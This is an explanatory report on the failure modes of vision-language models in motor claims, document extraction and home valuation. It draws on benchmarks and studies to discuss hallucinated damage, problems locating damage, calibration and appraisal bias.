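# Failure modes of vision-language models in high-stakes document and image decisions

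## How vision-language models enter claims and valuations

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can show it a photo of a dented car and ask which panels need repair, or give it a photographed invoice and ask for the total and the date. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on VLMs. Insurers use or are testing these models to assess damage and take figures from documents, and some developers of valuation software want to use them to grade the condition of homes. The answers inform decisions about whether to pay a claim, how much to pay, and how much to lend against a house.

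### A motor claim from upload to payment

Take an invented but ordinary claim. A driver reversing out of a parking space scrapes a concrete pillar. Through the insurer's app she sends four photographs, a two-sentence account of what happened, and a garage's repair estimate for $1,840. Her policy covers collision damage above a deductible of $400, the part of any loss that she bears herself. A model can enter at every stage:

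1. Sorting the upload. The model *reads*: it labels each file as a photograph, an estimate or a licence, and takes the number plate and the mileage from the pictures.
2. The photographs. It *judges* which parts have damage, of what type, and how severe.
3. The written account. It *judges* whether a slow scrape against a pillar would leave these marks.
4. The repair estimate. It *reads* each line and the total, and *judges* whether the garage is charging for parts that look sound in the photographs.
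5. The policy. It *reads* the exclusions, the deductible and the limit, and *judges* whether the accident falls within the cover.
6. The outcome. It *decides*, or proposes a decision: pay, refuse, ask for another photograph, or pass the file to an adjuster, the person who settles claims for the insurer.

The last calculation is the payment, which under a basic policy is the cost of covered repairs minus the deductible, up to the policy limit. Here that is $1,840 − $400 = $1,440. If the model misreads the 8 as a 3, the total becomes $1,340 and the payment drops to $940, even if every later step is done correctly.

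Most of the reading and judging tasks on this list already have test questions. In *INS-MMBench*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2024) went through the stages of an insurance contract and turned what staff look for in pictures into 22 tasks, such as identifying the license plate, mileage, damaged part and severity of damage. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) uses the vision model only for an early assessment of physical damage and leaves the conversion to a sum of money to the insurer's own cost and coverage calculations. A prototype in *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (2026) goes further. A separate program outlines the damage, and language models then draft a damage report, a coverage section, an action plan and the claim letter. Evaluators gave 50 of those letters an average of 3.8 out of 5. The most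 common fault in the letters, which are meant to support a payment, was a vague, generic repair cost.

No model can judge damage that the photographs don't show. Claims Mag's *Visual AI risks missing the damage that matters in motor claims* (2026) reports an analysis by Laird, a British vehicle-engineering firm, which found that about 60% of the items linked to taking a car apart were missing from comparable initial assessments. Laird sells engineering assessments, so it has an interest in the finding. Its example is still fair, since a photograph can show a broken bumper without showing why a wheel sits 20 mm too far back.

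### A mortgage valuation

When a buyer in the United States applies for a mortgage, the lender usually orders an appraisal. The appraiser visits the house, measures the floor area, takes photographs, and grades the condition on a scale from C1 to C6. She then picks recent sales of similar homes, adjusts their prices for the differences, and settles on a value, which limits how much the lender will lend. A vision-language model could read floor plans and sales listings, grade the condition from the photographs, or estimate the value. Automated valuation models (AVMs) have estimated values from property data and comparable sales since the 1990s, mostly without using images.

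Photographs matter more when the appraiser doesn't visit the house. In a hybrid appraisal, someone else inspects it and the appraiser works from that person's record, so she sees roughly what a model would see. A waiver removes the appraisal, sometimes in exchange for an inspection. *The Architecture of Trust* (Teikari, Jarrell and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025, 84.5% of loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, had traditional appraisals, 13.5% had waivers and about 2% had waivers with an inspection.

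Human appraisals are an unreliable standard for these models. Teikari and colleagues cite a study of 8,531 homes that different appraisers had valued within a short time of each other. The appraisers chose the same condition grade only 32.3% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the floor areas they reported differed by more than 100 square feet. A model trained on appraisers' grades therefore learns from labels that another appraiser would often have disagreed with.

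### Inside the model

Before a VLM can answer, software resizes the picture and cuts it into small square patches. The vision encoder, a neural network, turns the patches into vectors, long lists of numbers that capture shapes, colours and textures. A connecting layer then converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. This layer can be very small. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (2026), the open model MiniGPT-4 produced rich descriptions with just one such layer between a language model and an encoder that its developers left unchanged.

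The language model now has one sequence in front of it: the image vectors v and the words of the question q. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these steps:

P(y | v, q) = P(y₁ | v, q) × P(y₂ | y₁, v, q) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, v, q) × …

This procedure can produce an answer even when the vectors don't contain it. If the price on an invoice is blurred, some number still has the highest probability, perhaps because it is common on such invoices, and the model can write that number as fluently as it would a legible one.

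Resizing is one way for the answer to get lost. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Stage Claim Document Understanding*, describe a working system at Fullerton Health, a healthcare company that handles tens of millions of claims a year across Asia. Customers' files can reach 50 megabytes, so the system shrinks large images to 1,024 pixels, a size that the developers consider sufficient for text, tables and handwriting. Some arithmetic shows what is at stake, if 1,024 pixels is the longer side. A typical phone photograph is about 4,000 pixels wide. When a car 4.5 metres long fills that width, each pixel covers about 1.1 mm, and a scratch 2 mm wide takes up nearly two pixels. After shrinking, each pixel covers 4.4 mm. The scratch fills less than half a pixel and blends into the paint around it. (A close-up of the panel avoids most of the loss.)

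Small print loses detail in the same way. In a full-page photograph of an A4 invoice, a digit 2 mm tall shrinks from about 27 pixels to 7, and the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 is then about one pixel wide. If each vector represents a square 28 pixels on a side, a plausible size, the whole page becomes roughly 1,000 vectors, and a single vector may represent several digits.

### Separate parts that an auditor can inspect

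An older claims system divides the work among separate parts, each of which leaves a record. Character recognition turns a page into text, a damage detector marks dents on a photograph, and written rules compare the results with the policy. If the driver above receives $940, an auditor can open the recognised text, find $1,340 where the page has $1,840, and conclude that the detector and the rules worked properly. A VLM that produces a recommendation directly from the files leaves only that recommendation and any explanation it generates by the same process.

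In practice, developers combine the two designs. Fullerton's system runs character recognition software alongside a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a compact open model from 2025. The recognition software gives each piece of text a position on the page and a confidence score, and the VLM identifies which text is the total, the provider or the visit date. The developers also tried using the VLM to classify documents by type. It was right about 70% of the time, while logistic regression, a much older statistical method, reached 87% using only word frequencies. They now use the VLM mainly to read the title of each page, which it usually does with over 95% accuracy.

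Cheng and colleagues tested the system on 4,200 documents and found that it extracted 87% of fields correctly in Singapore and 75% in Vietnam. Handwritten claim amounts on dotted lines caused misreadings, and when a page had several dates, the VLM sometimes chose the wrong one. The borrowed confidence score does little to help catch a wrong date, because it reflects how clearly the software recognised the characters, and a legible date can belong to the wrong visit.

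### Who bears a wrong decision

Errors by a vision-language model can lead an insurer to overpay a claim or wrongly refuse money it owes. Suppose a driver hits a pillar and the garage's estimate includes a door that the pillar never touched. If the model reports damage to that door, the insurer overpays, and its other customers later bear the cost through their premiums. If the model reads the estimate's total as $500 too low, the driver is underpaid by that amount. For a given model, stricter approval usually reduces overpayments but increases wrongful refusals, a tradeoff that can't be seen in a single accuracy figure. Complaints are also a skewed measure of errors, because customers have more reason to object to a refusal than to report an overpayment.

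In lending, if a valuation is too high, the house may not cover the loan if the borrower defaults, and the buyer has probably paid too much. A valuation that is too low can make the buyer lose the house or have to find more cash. Human appraisers tend to value homes too high. Fannie Mae research summarised by Teikari and colleagues found that knowing the agreed sale price led appraisers to value an additional 23% of properties at or above it. A model trained on past appraisals would presumably learn the same bias.

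People are more likely to catch such errors when the output is grounded, meaning that each statement is linked to the part of the image or document that supports it. If a system returns a total of 1,650,000 dong and draws a box around that number on the page, a clerk can check it at a glance. A hallucination is a statement that the input does not support, such as "cracked headlamp" in a damage report when the photograph shows an intact one.

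Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system marks 100 invoice totals as 90% certain, about 90 of them should be correct. If only 70 are correct, a clerk who trusts the score lets through 30 errors when she expects about 10. The confidence that VLMs state in their own answers is often unreliable.

### How widely insurers and valuers use them

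Surveys rarely cover VLMs separately, so the adoption figures are for broader categories. The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, a term that includes text-only models. Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Internal tools, such as those that extract data from invoices and medical reports, made up 64% of the reported uses. The insurers named hallucination as the top risk. *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, a law firm's summary of EIOPA's report (Mitton and Smith, 2026), notes that keeping a person in the loop remains a core principle.

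Claims Mag cites an Insurance Times survey in which 38% of insurance organisations used AI, and 35% of those, or about 13% of all respondents, used it for image recognition and damage assessment. The figure does not separate VLMs from older damage detectors.

American figures are older and come from surveys dated 2021 to 2023, so the image models they cover were presumably single-purpose detectors. Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, a memorandum for the association of US state insurance regulators, counted 55 car insurers and 36 home insurers that used models to evaluate images of losses, out of about 190 surveyed in each group. Fifty car insurers but only two home insurers used models to help set the settlement amount. Over 60% of the home insurers' image models supported a human decision. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), who reviewed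 the whole series of surveys in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, also found that AI in claims more often assists people than replaces them.

Fullerton's system is in daily use. It processes tens of thousands of claims a week and fills in a form that the customer can correct before submitting. The car-damage pipeline that drafts claim letters is a demonstration. *The Architecture of Trust* proposes a framework for home-valuation systems that others might build.

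### How reliable current models are

The best public models rarely fail easy visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, some in text alone and some with images. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt.

The researchers also used a stricter measure. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants, asked each model every question six times, and calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six for each variant, sixteen in all, would all be right. One wrong answer in six cuts a question's score to a third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers from six exclude it. On this measure the top five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

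Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Reading text in images was among the hardest categories for models, though it was among the easiest for people. More computation at answering time did little to improve results on vision tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by 3 points on vision tasks.

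Two easy safeguards for an insurer, asking the model the same question again and asking another company's model, look weaker in light of these results. GPT-6.2 Astra was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%, so it tended to fail the same questions every time. Kelly and colleagues found that different models also tend to fail the same variant. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three caused little trouble.

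The exam is no substitute for a test on claims. It includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, and most of its images came from an image generator. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly in one unaided attempt, but nobody measured their consistency across repeats and variants.

Fullerton chose a compact model because large ones cost too much to run at its scale and privacy rules restrict sending medical records to outside services. Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest in the exam, with 68.7% on a single try and 18.6% on the consistency measure.

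## Assessing car damage from photographs

To settle a claim, an insurer needs to know what kind of damage a car has, which parts are damaged, how large the damage is, and whether anything behind the panels is bent or broken. Vision-language models are good at naming damage in a photograph but much less reliable at locating it and judging its size. An exterior photograph also often can't show what is behind a bumper.

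### Labels that follow the repair bill

The standard public test collection is *CarDD* (Wang, Li and Wu, 2022), which contains 4,000 photographs from Flickr and Shutterstock. A team of 20 people, including five damage experts from the Chinese insurer Ping An, outlined more than 9,000 areas of damage and labelled each as a dent, scratch, crack, shattered glass, broken lamp or flat tyre.

The labels follow Ping An's claim rules, so they reflect how repairs are charged. Where a crack, a dent and a scratch overlap, annotators record only the crack, because it usually requires welding or a new part. A dent takes priority over a scratch because it needs metalwork as well as paint. A scrape across two doors counts as two areas because a garage charges for each door. Several neighbouring dents on one door count as one area because their number doesn't affect the price.

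The ranking also shows why it matters that a model identifies the type of damage correctly. If it labels a cracked bumper as scratched, the estimate may cover only a coat of paint when the car needs a new bumper.

### Naming the damage

*Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment*, by Hogale, Pai and Ravi of Northeastern University, used CarDD to test a small, 2-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-VL. The researchers ran it in compressed form on a local machine. With no training on the task, it named the damage type correctly 87.3% of the time. An image-only classifier that the researchers trained was correct 29.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing among six types. But that classifier was a weak baseline because it was a small add-on to another model and had little training.

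*Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) reports a fairer comparison on a different set of photographs, again with six damage types. A convolutional neural network, a common type of image-only classifier, was trained on 900 photographs and correctly named the damage in 83.7% of 300 new ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 82.3% without training on the task and 88.0% after fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples. GPT-4o got four fewer photographs right than the network without fine-tuning, and 13 more with it. Nobody tuned any of the three systems for its best possible score, so differences of this size are weak evidence of which kind is better at naming damage.

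Both tests are easier than assessing a real claim, because every photograph showed damage. The prompt also required GPT-4o to choose one of the six damage types, with no option for an undamaged car, so a model that follows the prompt will report damage even when there is none.

### Finding the damage on the car

When Hogale and colleagues asked the same small Qwen-VL model to mark the damage with a box or pixel coordinates, it failed consistently. It marked reflections as damage, missed long scratches entirely, and gave different locations for almost identical crops. The researchers describe these failures but did not count them, and note that a larger or uncompressed model might do better.

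Some evidence suggests that larger models assess car damage more accurately than small ones. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs*, asked four models to describe damage in photographs. GPT-4o was right in all 13 cases and the older GPT-4V in 11. Two small models, LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3-Vision, were each right in 10, but they sometimes reported damage on undamaged parts because of reflections or because the photograph showed only part of the car. Thirteen cases are too few to rank the models.

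The two larger models had a different problem with location. They sometimes gave left and right as seen from the driver's seat and sometimes as seen in the photograph. In a photograph taken from the front, the car's left headlamp appears on the right, so a garage that reads "left headlamp" in a report could order the wrong one.

Reflections can cause errors because a bright streak on dark paint can look just like a scratch. Someone walking around the car can tell them apart because only the reflection moves. A second photograph from another angle would allow the same check if the model compares the two.

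Locating small damage remains hard for newer models, at least in road inspection. In *WildRoadBench*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models drone photographs of damaged roads and asked them to mark the damage. The leading commercial models earned less than half the possible score. Every open model did very badly on small targets, and newer generations were not consistently better than older ones. Like a crack in a road, a scratch on a car door can be thin, faint and easy to confuse with the surface around it, although the two are different targets.

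### Reports of damage that isn't there

Hogale and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure how often a model describes damage that the car doesn't have. They used a larger model, Qwen3.5-VL with 9 billion parameters, and scored 100 reports for each of three kinds of input, balanced across the six damage types.

| What the model received | Reports with unsupported damage |
|---|---|
| A written description of the incident, no photograph | 92% |
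| The photograph alone | 78% |
| The photograph with a damage map drawn on it, and a summary of the damage | 31% |

A report counted as a hallucination if it mentioned a type or location of damage that the human-made outlines in CarDD didn't support. Software scored the reports first, and a person settled the unclear cases.

The 92% is unsurprising, because a model that can't see the car has to guess where the damage is. It is still a warning to any insurer that drafts damage reports from the driver's account. (An appendix to the paper calls the text-only output "correct but generic", which is hard to reconcile with 92%. It may describe an earlier version of the prompt.)

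With the photograph alone, the model usually detected damage but couldn't locate it. The 78% therefore includes real dents placed on the wrong panel as well as nonexistent ones. Either error could lead an insurer to pay for the wrong part.

The 31% figure needs the most care because the damage map came from the same human-made outlines used for scoring. The model's input already contained the correct answer, and 31 out of 100 reports still went beyond it. In a working system, the map would come from software that misses some damage and marks some sound paint as damaged. A language model could then follow the map exactly and still describe a reflection as a scratch. Hogale and colleagues didn't measure hallucination with predicted maps or repeat the test with the 2-billion-parameter model that their own pipeline uses.

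CarDD's labelling rules may also have affected the counts. Where a scratch overlaps a dent, the outlines record only the dent. A report that mentions both would be correct, but strict scoring would count the scratch as a hallucination. This would mostly affect reports written from the photograph alone, because the model had no information about which damage the annotators had left out. Some of the improvement from 78% to 31% could therefore come from the map showing how the annotators label damage, rather than from the model identifying damage more accurately.

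### The errors of a dedicated damage detector

A segmentation model decides for each pixel whether it belongs to a damaged area, and its output is a map. Researchers judge the map by its overlap with the human outline:

overlap = area that both mark as damage ÷ area that either marks as damage

This measure penalizes small position errors heavily when the damage is thin. Suppose a scratch is 4 pixels wide and the model marks a strip of the same width, shifted sideways by 2 pixels. The scratch and the marked strip share 2 pixels of width and together cover 6, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. A person would say the model had found the scratch, but the score is below the usual threshold of 0.5.

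Hogale and colleagues' segmentation model, TinyDamage, left about 41% of the damage unmarked. For tiny damage, it reached an overlap of 0.05 in 35% of cases and 0.5 in only 4%. These figures are uncertain because they come from one training run and few examples, and a simpler version of the model found all the tiny damage in the test set at a threshold of 0.1.

The older results from Wang and colleagues are based on more data and show the same weakness. They scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector finds, names and outlines damage without false alarms. Their best model scored about 90 for flat tyres and shattered glass and 71 for broken lamps, but only 40.5 for dents, 34.3 for scratches and 16.6 for cracks, over 90% of which covered less area than a square of 128 by 128 pixels. The detectors also labelled reflections as damage, so this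 error is not limited to models that use language.

A detector's training can determine whether it finds small damage at all. One common technique, focal loss, gives more weight to examples that are difficult for the model. When Wang and colleagues added it to their detector, the score for cracks rose from 9.8 to 16.6. But when Hogale and colleagues trained TinyDamage with focal loss alone, it stopped detecting tiny damage completely. They suspect that the hardest pixels in tiny damage are so ambiguous that the model learned to leave them unmarked. An insurer buying a detector would do well to test it on hairline cracks, since high scores on tyres and windscreens can produce a good average even if the detector misses cracks.

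Wang and colleagues also tested 500 photographs of undamaged cars, some with reflections, snow or dirt. A separate classifier removed 449 of them, and the detectors marked damage in 10 of the remaining 51, a false alarm rate of 2% across all 500. Hogale and colleagues' test of written reports included no undamaged cars, so the two studies' rates can't be compared directly.

The errors also look different to the person checking them. A detector's false alarm is a coloured patch on the photograph, so a claims handler can check the paint underneath. A vision-language model can also describe a cracked headlamp that isn't there and explain how it cracked.

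Hogale and colleagues' pipeline also failed in 4% of the steps that passed the map to a language model, because photographs with many small areas of damage produced more input than the model could take. The 96% that succeeded therefore over-represent cars with simpler damage.

### Newer models still misjudge severity

Damage assessment is one part of INS-MMBench, the insurance test described earlier. The version Lin and colleagues published in 2025 has basic tasks, 12 broader task groups and five scenarios closer to real insurance work. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and the open model LLaVA. Both are now well behind the best available models, so the results are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to what an insurer could buy today.

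A more recent test, *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer insurance tasks but much newer models. The researchers, who work at the company Relantic, tested 26 models in October, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They created the pictures of solar installations and damaged cars with 3D graphics software, so they knew the exact type and size of every dent.

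On average, the models identified a dent, scratch or rust mark correctly 89% of the time but judged its severity correctly only 61% of the time. The best model judged severity correctly 75% of the time. The prompt defined damage as minor if it covered less than about 100 square centimetres, moderate if it covered 100 to 500, and severe if it covered more. A square dent 9 cm across (81 square centimetres) is therefore minor, while one 11 cm across (121 square centimetres) is moderate. To tell them apart, a model has to estimate the dent's actual size from a photograph that has no ruler for scale.

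Measurement was generally the models' weakest skill. When asked to read a tape measure where it crossed the edge of a solar panel, they came within an eighth of an inch only 11% of the time on average. Models that were good at measuring also tended to be good at judging what a picture showed, but skill at reading text had no detectable link with that judgment. An insurer therefore can't assume that the model that reads invoices best will also be best at assessing car damage.

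Computer-made dents may differ from real ones, so Perrault and colleagues also tested the models on 63 photographs of real damaged panels. Models that did better on the artificial pictures tended to do better on the real ones, with a rank correlation of at least 0.63. This supports the models' ranking, though their exact scores could still differ on real claims. Only one of the researchers graded the severity of the real damage, so those grades may contain errors.

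The models did much better on good photographs. A usable picture of damage had to face the panel squarely from about arm's length and include part of the next panel. Across all the tasks, the models scored 0.71 on randomly taken pictures that met these requirements and 0.50 on those that didn't. An app could ask the driver for a better picture, but models are poor at identifying which pictures are good enough. The best model scored 0.61 out of 1 on this task, about the same as a single human rater at 0.59.

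The wording of the prompt can also change how often a cheap model reports faults. In three of the solar tasks, Perrault and colleagues first asked whether a picture was acceptable and then about specific faults. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reported a fault in 125 of 150 pictures, but in 66 when they left out the first question. Results barely changed for seven of the nine models they tested this way, so the effect may be limited to cheaper models. An insurer that asks a model to approve or reject a claim and list the damage in the same prompt should still check whether the first question affects the answer to the second.

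### What an exterior photograph can't settle

CarDD covers damage on the surface of the car, so even a model with a perfect score on it could miss a bent suspension arm. A bumper can spring back into shape after a collision even though the force passed through it and damaged the parts behind it. A photograph may show clues, such as an uneven gap between two panels. Such clues are reasons to take the car apart and inspect it, but they rarely show which part has failed.

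The engineering firm Laird drew its findings on hidden damage, mentioned earlier, from more than 250,000 supplementary assessments, according to Claims Mag. Engineers make these after the first estimate, often once a garage has started work. Laird flagged about one item in eight as needing further engineering attention. Its figure of 60% for strip-down items missing from initial assessments shows that hidden damage is a real problem, but it isn't the share of all claims with hidden damage, because the sample contains only cars that needed a second assessment. The figure also doesn't show that software misses more than a person looking at the same photographs.

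A photograph also can't reliably show when the damage happened. Suppose the driver who scraped a pillar already had a dent in her door from a shopping trolley. Rust would suggest that the dent was old, but a fresh-looking dent could be a day or a year old. CarDD's labels don't record when damage occurred. They also merge neighbouring dents on the same part, so a model trained on them learns to treat the trolley's dent and the pillar's as one.

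The best evidence of earlier damage is an earlier photograph. A car hire company can photograph each car before and after the rental and compare the two. A motor insurer often has no picture from before the accident and has to rely on the driver's account, which a model may trust too much, or on inspection by an engineer. (The photograph itself may also be fake.)

Feng and colleagues gave four models 15 accident photographs and asked for the make, model, number plate and estimated repair cost, among other details. None gave a cost, which was arguably right, because repair cost depends on hidden damage as well as on parts, paint and local labour rates. The small models guessed more often on the other details. If each photograph had five fields, as the scoring suggests, GPT-4o answered 44 of the 75 and got 5 wrong, while Phi-3-Vision answered 48 and got 18 wrong.

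A system can calculate the repair cost separately, as Hogale and colleagues' pipeline does by applying fixed rules to the damaged area and parts. The estimate then depends on the detector finding the right area.

### The case for photographs and the engineers' objections

Supporters of photo assessment base their case mainly on small insurance claims. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that automatic detection of minor scratches, dents and cracks could save car insurers a great deal of time and money. In Perrault and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $16.36 for 1,378 pictures, or about 1.2 cents each. They estimated that a person might cost 0.8 to 12 cents a picture, so most of the saving would have to come from avoiding an engineer's visit and the wait for it.

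The test results do not fit this argument well. Detectors have the most trouble finding minor scratches, dents and cracks, while the shattered windscreens and flat tyres they find easily are also obvious to the driver. The argument can still hold if mistakes on small claims cost less than sending an engineer to every car. That depends on how often a small scrape hides expensive damage, which none of these tests measured.

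Laird uses image assessment in its own work and considers it well suited to obvious panel damage and to checking returned hire cars. But it objects to treating a description of the visible damage as a complete assessment. Laird's director, Nik Ellis, told Claims Mag that if a system can't see a part, "it shouldn't be allowed to assume" the part is undamaged.

Software that followed that principle would record each part as damaged, undamaged or not visible, and would list the suspension as not visible until someone inspected it. Laird also wants to use its past assessments to predict where hidden damage is likely. A vision-language model could identify the area of impact from the photographs, and an engineer could then check the records to see which parts behind it had most often needed repair in similar accidents.

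## Judging homes from photographs: price, condition and roofs

Two houses on the same street can have the same floor area and number of bedrooms and still sell for very different prices if one has a new kitchen and the other damp walls. Automated valuation models (AVMs), which mostly don't use images, miss much of this difference. Photographs can show some of it. In published tests they make price estimates more accurate, but vision-language models often misidentify building materials and explain little of the variation in prices between neighbourhoods. Home insurers also use photographs taken from aeroplanes to judge roofs.

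### How a condition grade changes a price

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Real Estate Appraisal*, describe two main ways to use a photograph in a price model. The photograph can be rated, for example by grading a kitchen's condition or luxury, or it can be converted into a list of numbers, from which the model learns which numbers go with high prices. The second method is quicker, but its numbers are harder to understand and check than a rating because no single number represents a feature such as a worn carpet.

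Restb.ai, a company that sells photo-based ratings, explains the demand for them in *Collateral Valuation Reimagined*. Many automated valuation models (AVMs) have no direct information about a home's condition, so their developers estimate it from the age of the house, building permits or the agent's description. These estimates can be wrong because old houses get renovated, some renovations need no permit, and agents tend to describe the homes they sell favourably. Restb.ai first modelled its scores on the appraisers' C1 to C6 scale, where C1 is the best.

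A simple price equation shows what such a grade does:

estimate = floor area × local price per square foot × (1 − d × (home's grade − grade of comparable homes))

Here d is the share of its value that a home loses with each step down the scale. Suppose d is 8% and an 1,800-square-foot house is in an area where comparable homes in C3 condition sell for $200 a square foot. If the house is also C3, the estimate is 1,800 × $200 = $360,000. If a model wrongly grades it C4 because the photographs are dark and cluttered, the estimate falls to $360,000 × 0.92 = $331,200. A lender that offers 80% of the value would then lend $264,960 instead of $288,000, and a buyer who had agreed to pay $360,000 would need another $23,040 in cash.

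The equation uses the difference between two grades, so if a model grades every house one step too low, the errors cancel. The greater risk is that it grades some homes too low and others too high, which could easily happen when the comparable homes have professional listing photographs and the owner of the house being valued has sent pictures from a phone.

An 8% error is large compared with that of good valuation software. According to Teikari and colleagues, the best automated valuation models have a median error below 5% in markets with plenty of recent sales. Appraisers often disagree about a home's condition, and even more often about its design quality, on which they agreed only 26.2% of the time.

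### What photographs add to a price estimate

The largest recent test is by Hossain, Das and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features*. They collected 52,917 Australian home sales from 2021 to 2023, with 264,255 photographs, and trained LightGBM, a model that combines many small decision trees, to predict prices. A language model extracted features such as "recently renovated" from the written listings. CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text but doesn't write answers, turned each photograph into numbers and helped sort the photographs into indoor, outdoor, mixed and floor plan.

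The table gives the price model's mean absolute error and root mean square error on sales that were not in its training data. Both are in normalised units, so the comparison between rows matters more than the numbers themselves. Root mean square error gives more weight to large errors than mean absolute error does.

| Information in the price model | Root mean square error | Mean absolute error |
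|---|---|---|
| Property and location data | 0.294 | 0.217 |
| The same data plus text | 0.158 | 0.110 |
| The same data plus photographs | 0.156 | 0.097 |
| The same data plus text and unsorted photographs | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| The same data plus text and sorted photographs | 0.125 | 0.079 |

Adding photographs cut the model's root mean square error by 47% when it had only property and location data, but by 21% when it already had the listing text. Much of what a photograph shows, such as a renovated kitchen or a view, is also in the agent's description. Developers of automated valuation models that already use listing text should expect the smaller gain.

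Even the 21% may be optimistic for a lender. Hossain and colleagues divided the sales at random, so the model could learn from homes that sold after the ones it was tested on, whereas a lender can only use earlier sales. They also removed small and blurry photographs first. The comparison with older methods is weaker than it looks, because the paper appears to list one result twice. It reports exactly the same errors for "hedonic regression", a conventional statistical price model, as for LightGBM with property data alone, although its other linear models did clearly worse on that data.

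The photographs may also have helped for reasons unrelated to condition. The system records whether a listing includes each of four kinds of picture, but it does not grade condition. Of the four, the outdoor category had the most influence on the estimates. Sellers are more likely to photograph a fine garden than a neglected one, so the presence of an outdoor picture is a clue to the price. The clue would stop working if sellers learned that any outdoor photograph raised the valuation.

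Vision-language models can produce the missing grades. In *Using AI to Improve Price Transparency in Real Estate Valuation*, a master's thesis at MIT, Xu (2025) had such models score photographs for aesthetic appeal, condition and how well the rooms go together. Xu tried three versions of the scoring and added the scores to a hedonic model based on conventional facts such as floor area and location. The scores made the estimates significantly more accurate. That supports using them to predict prices, but a score can predict prices without measuring condition. For example, good lighting and the seller's tasteful furniture may raise both the score and the sale price.

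*Measuring Product Quality Using Images* (Slonimczyk and Karapsin, 2026) similarly found that homes with higher quality scores from CLIP spent less time on the market. Buyers evidently respond to something the score reflects, but a lender cares more about what the house would sell for after a default, when nobody has staged it.

Earlier work found a smaller benefit from images. *Computer Vision and Real Estate* (2018) reported that in Boston, a home whose appearance was one standard deviation better was worth about 17% more, or $68,000 at the average price. But images added little accuracy to a model that already included the home's location and basic facts about it. Better-looking homes tend to be in more expensive places, so location already accounted for much of the information in the photographs. Exterior images did predict prices better than the variables that assessors had recorded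 in person.

### Naming materials and features

*Vision-Language Models for Automated Property Feature Extraction in Tax Assessment*, by Ribeiro, Saraiva and colleagues, tested how accurately models could identify building features in 878 photographs from 50 property listings. The Brazilian city of Goiânia bases its property tax partly on 11 such features, including flooring, roofing and cladding (the outer layer of a wall). For each feature, the model had to choose one option from the legal list. Two people with expertise in construction and appraisal had agreed on the correct answers.

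The researchers planned to test twelve models and reported results for eleven. They scored them by macro-F1, which combines how often a model's answers are right with how many of the correct answers it finds, averaged over the 11 features, with 1 as a perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 0.77, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.76, and the best open model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.64. LLaVA 13B scored 0.36. All of these models are now old. The listings were public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

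Accuracy varied widely between features, which the average doesn't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about the electrical installation in all 50 homes and about the structure in 98%. It identified the flooring correctly in 76%, the internal cladding in 30% and the external cladding in 26%. Qwen2.5 32B, a much weaker model overall, got the external cladding right in 68% of homes but the internal cladding in only 2%. A city or lender that chose a model by its average score could end up with the wrong one for the feature that matters most to its valuations.

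The near-perfect scores for structure, roofing, and electrical and sanitary installations are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because they are consistent with a test in which all 50 homes had the same correct answer for each feature. If so, a program that always gave that answer would score 100% without looking at the photographs. A fairer test would include houses with unusual roofs or old wiring, where a wrong answer changes the tax.

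The sanitary installation is hard to judge from photographs because most plumbing is inside the walls and floors. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct answer for 72% of homes, but Ribeiro and colleagues think it guessed from visible toilets, sinks and taps, which would be an example of an answer driven by expectation. They suggest that Qwen2.5 32B, which got none right, was more cautious about what the photographs didn't show. As with a car's suspension, "not visible" would be a more useful answer, since a new sink can be connected to fifty-year-old pipes.

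### Estimating prices for a neighbourhood

*CityLens* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 vision-language models on several social and economic measures of an area, including average house prices. Each area came with ten street photographs and one satellite image. In the main test, a model scored 13 visible features in the street photographs, such as greenery and building façades, and a simple statistical model predicted the price from the average scores.

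Accuracy here is measured by R², the share of the variation in prices that the predictions explain. A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average for every area, and 1 means they are perfect. The vision-language models scored between 0.036 and 0.243. UrbanVLP, a system built specifically for urban measures, reached 0.559.

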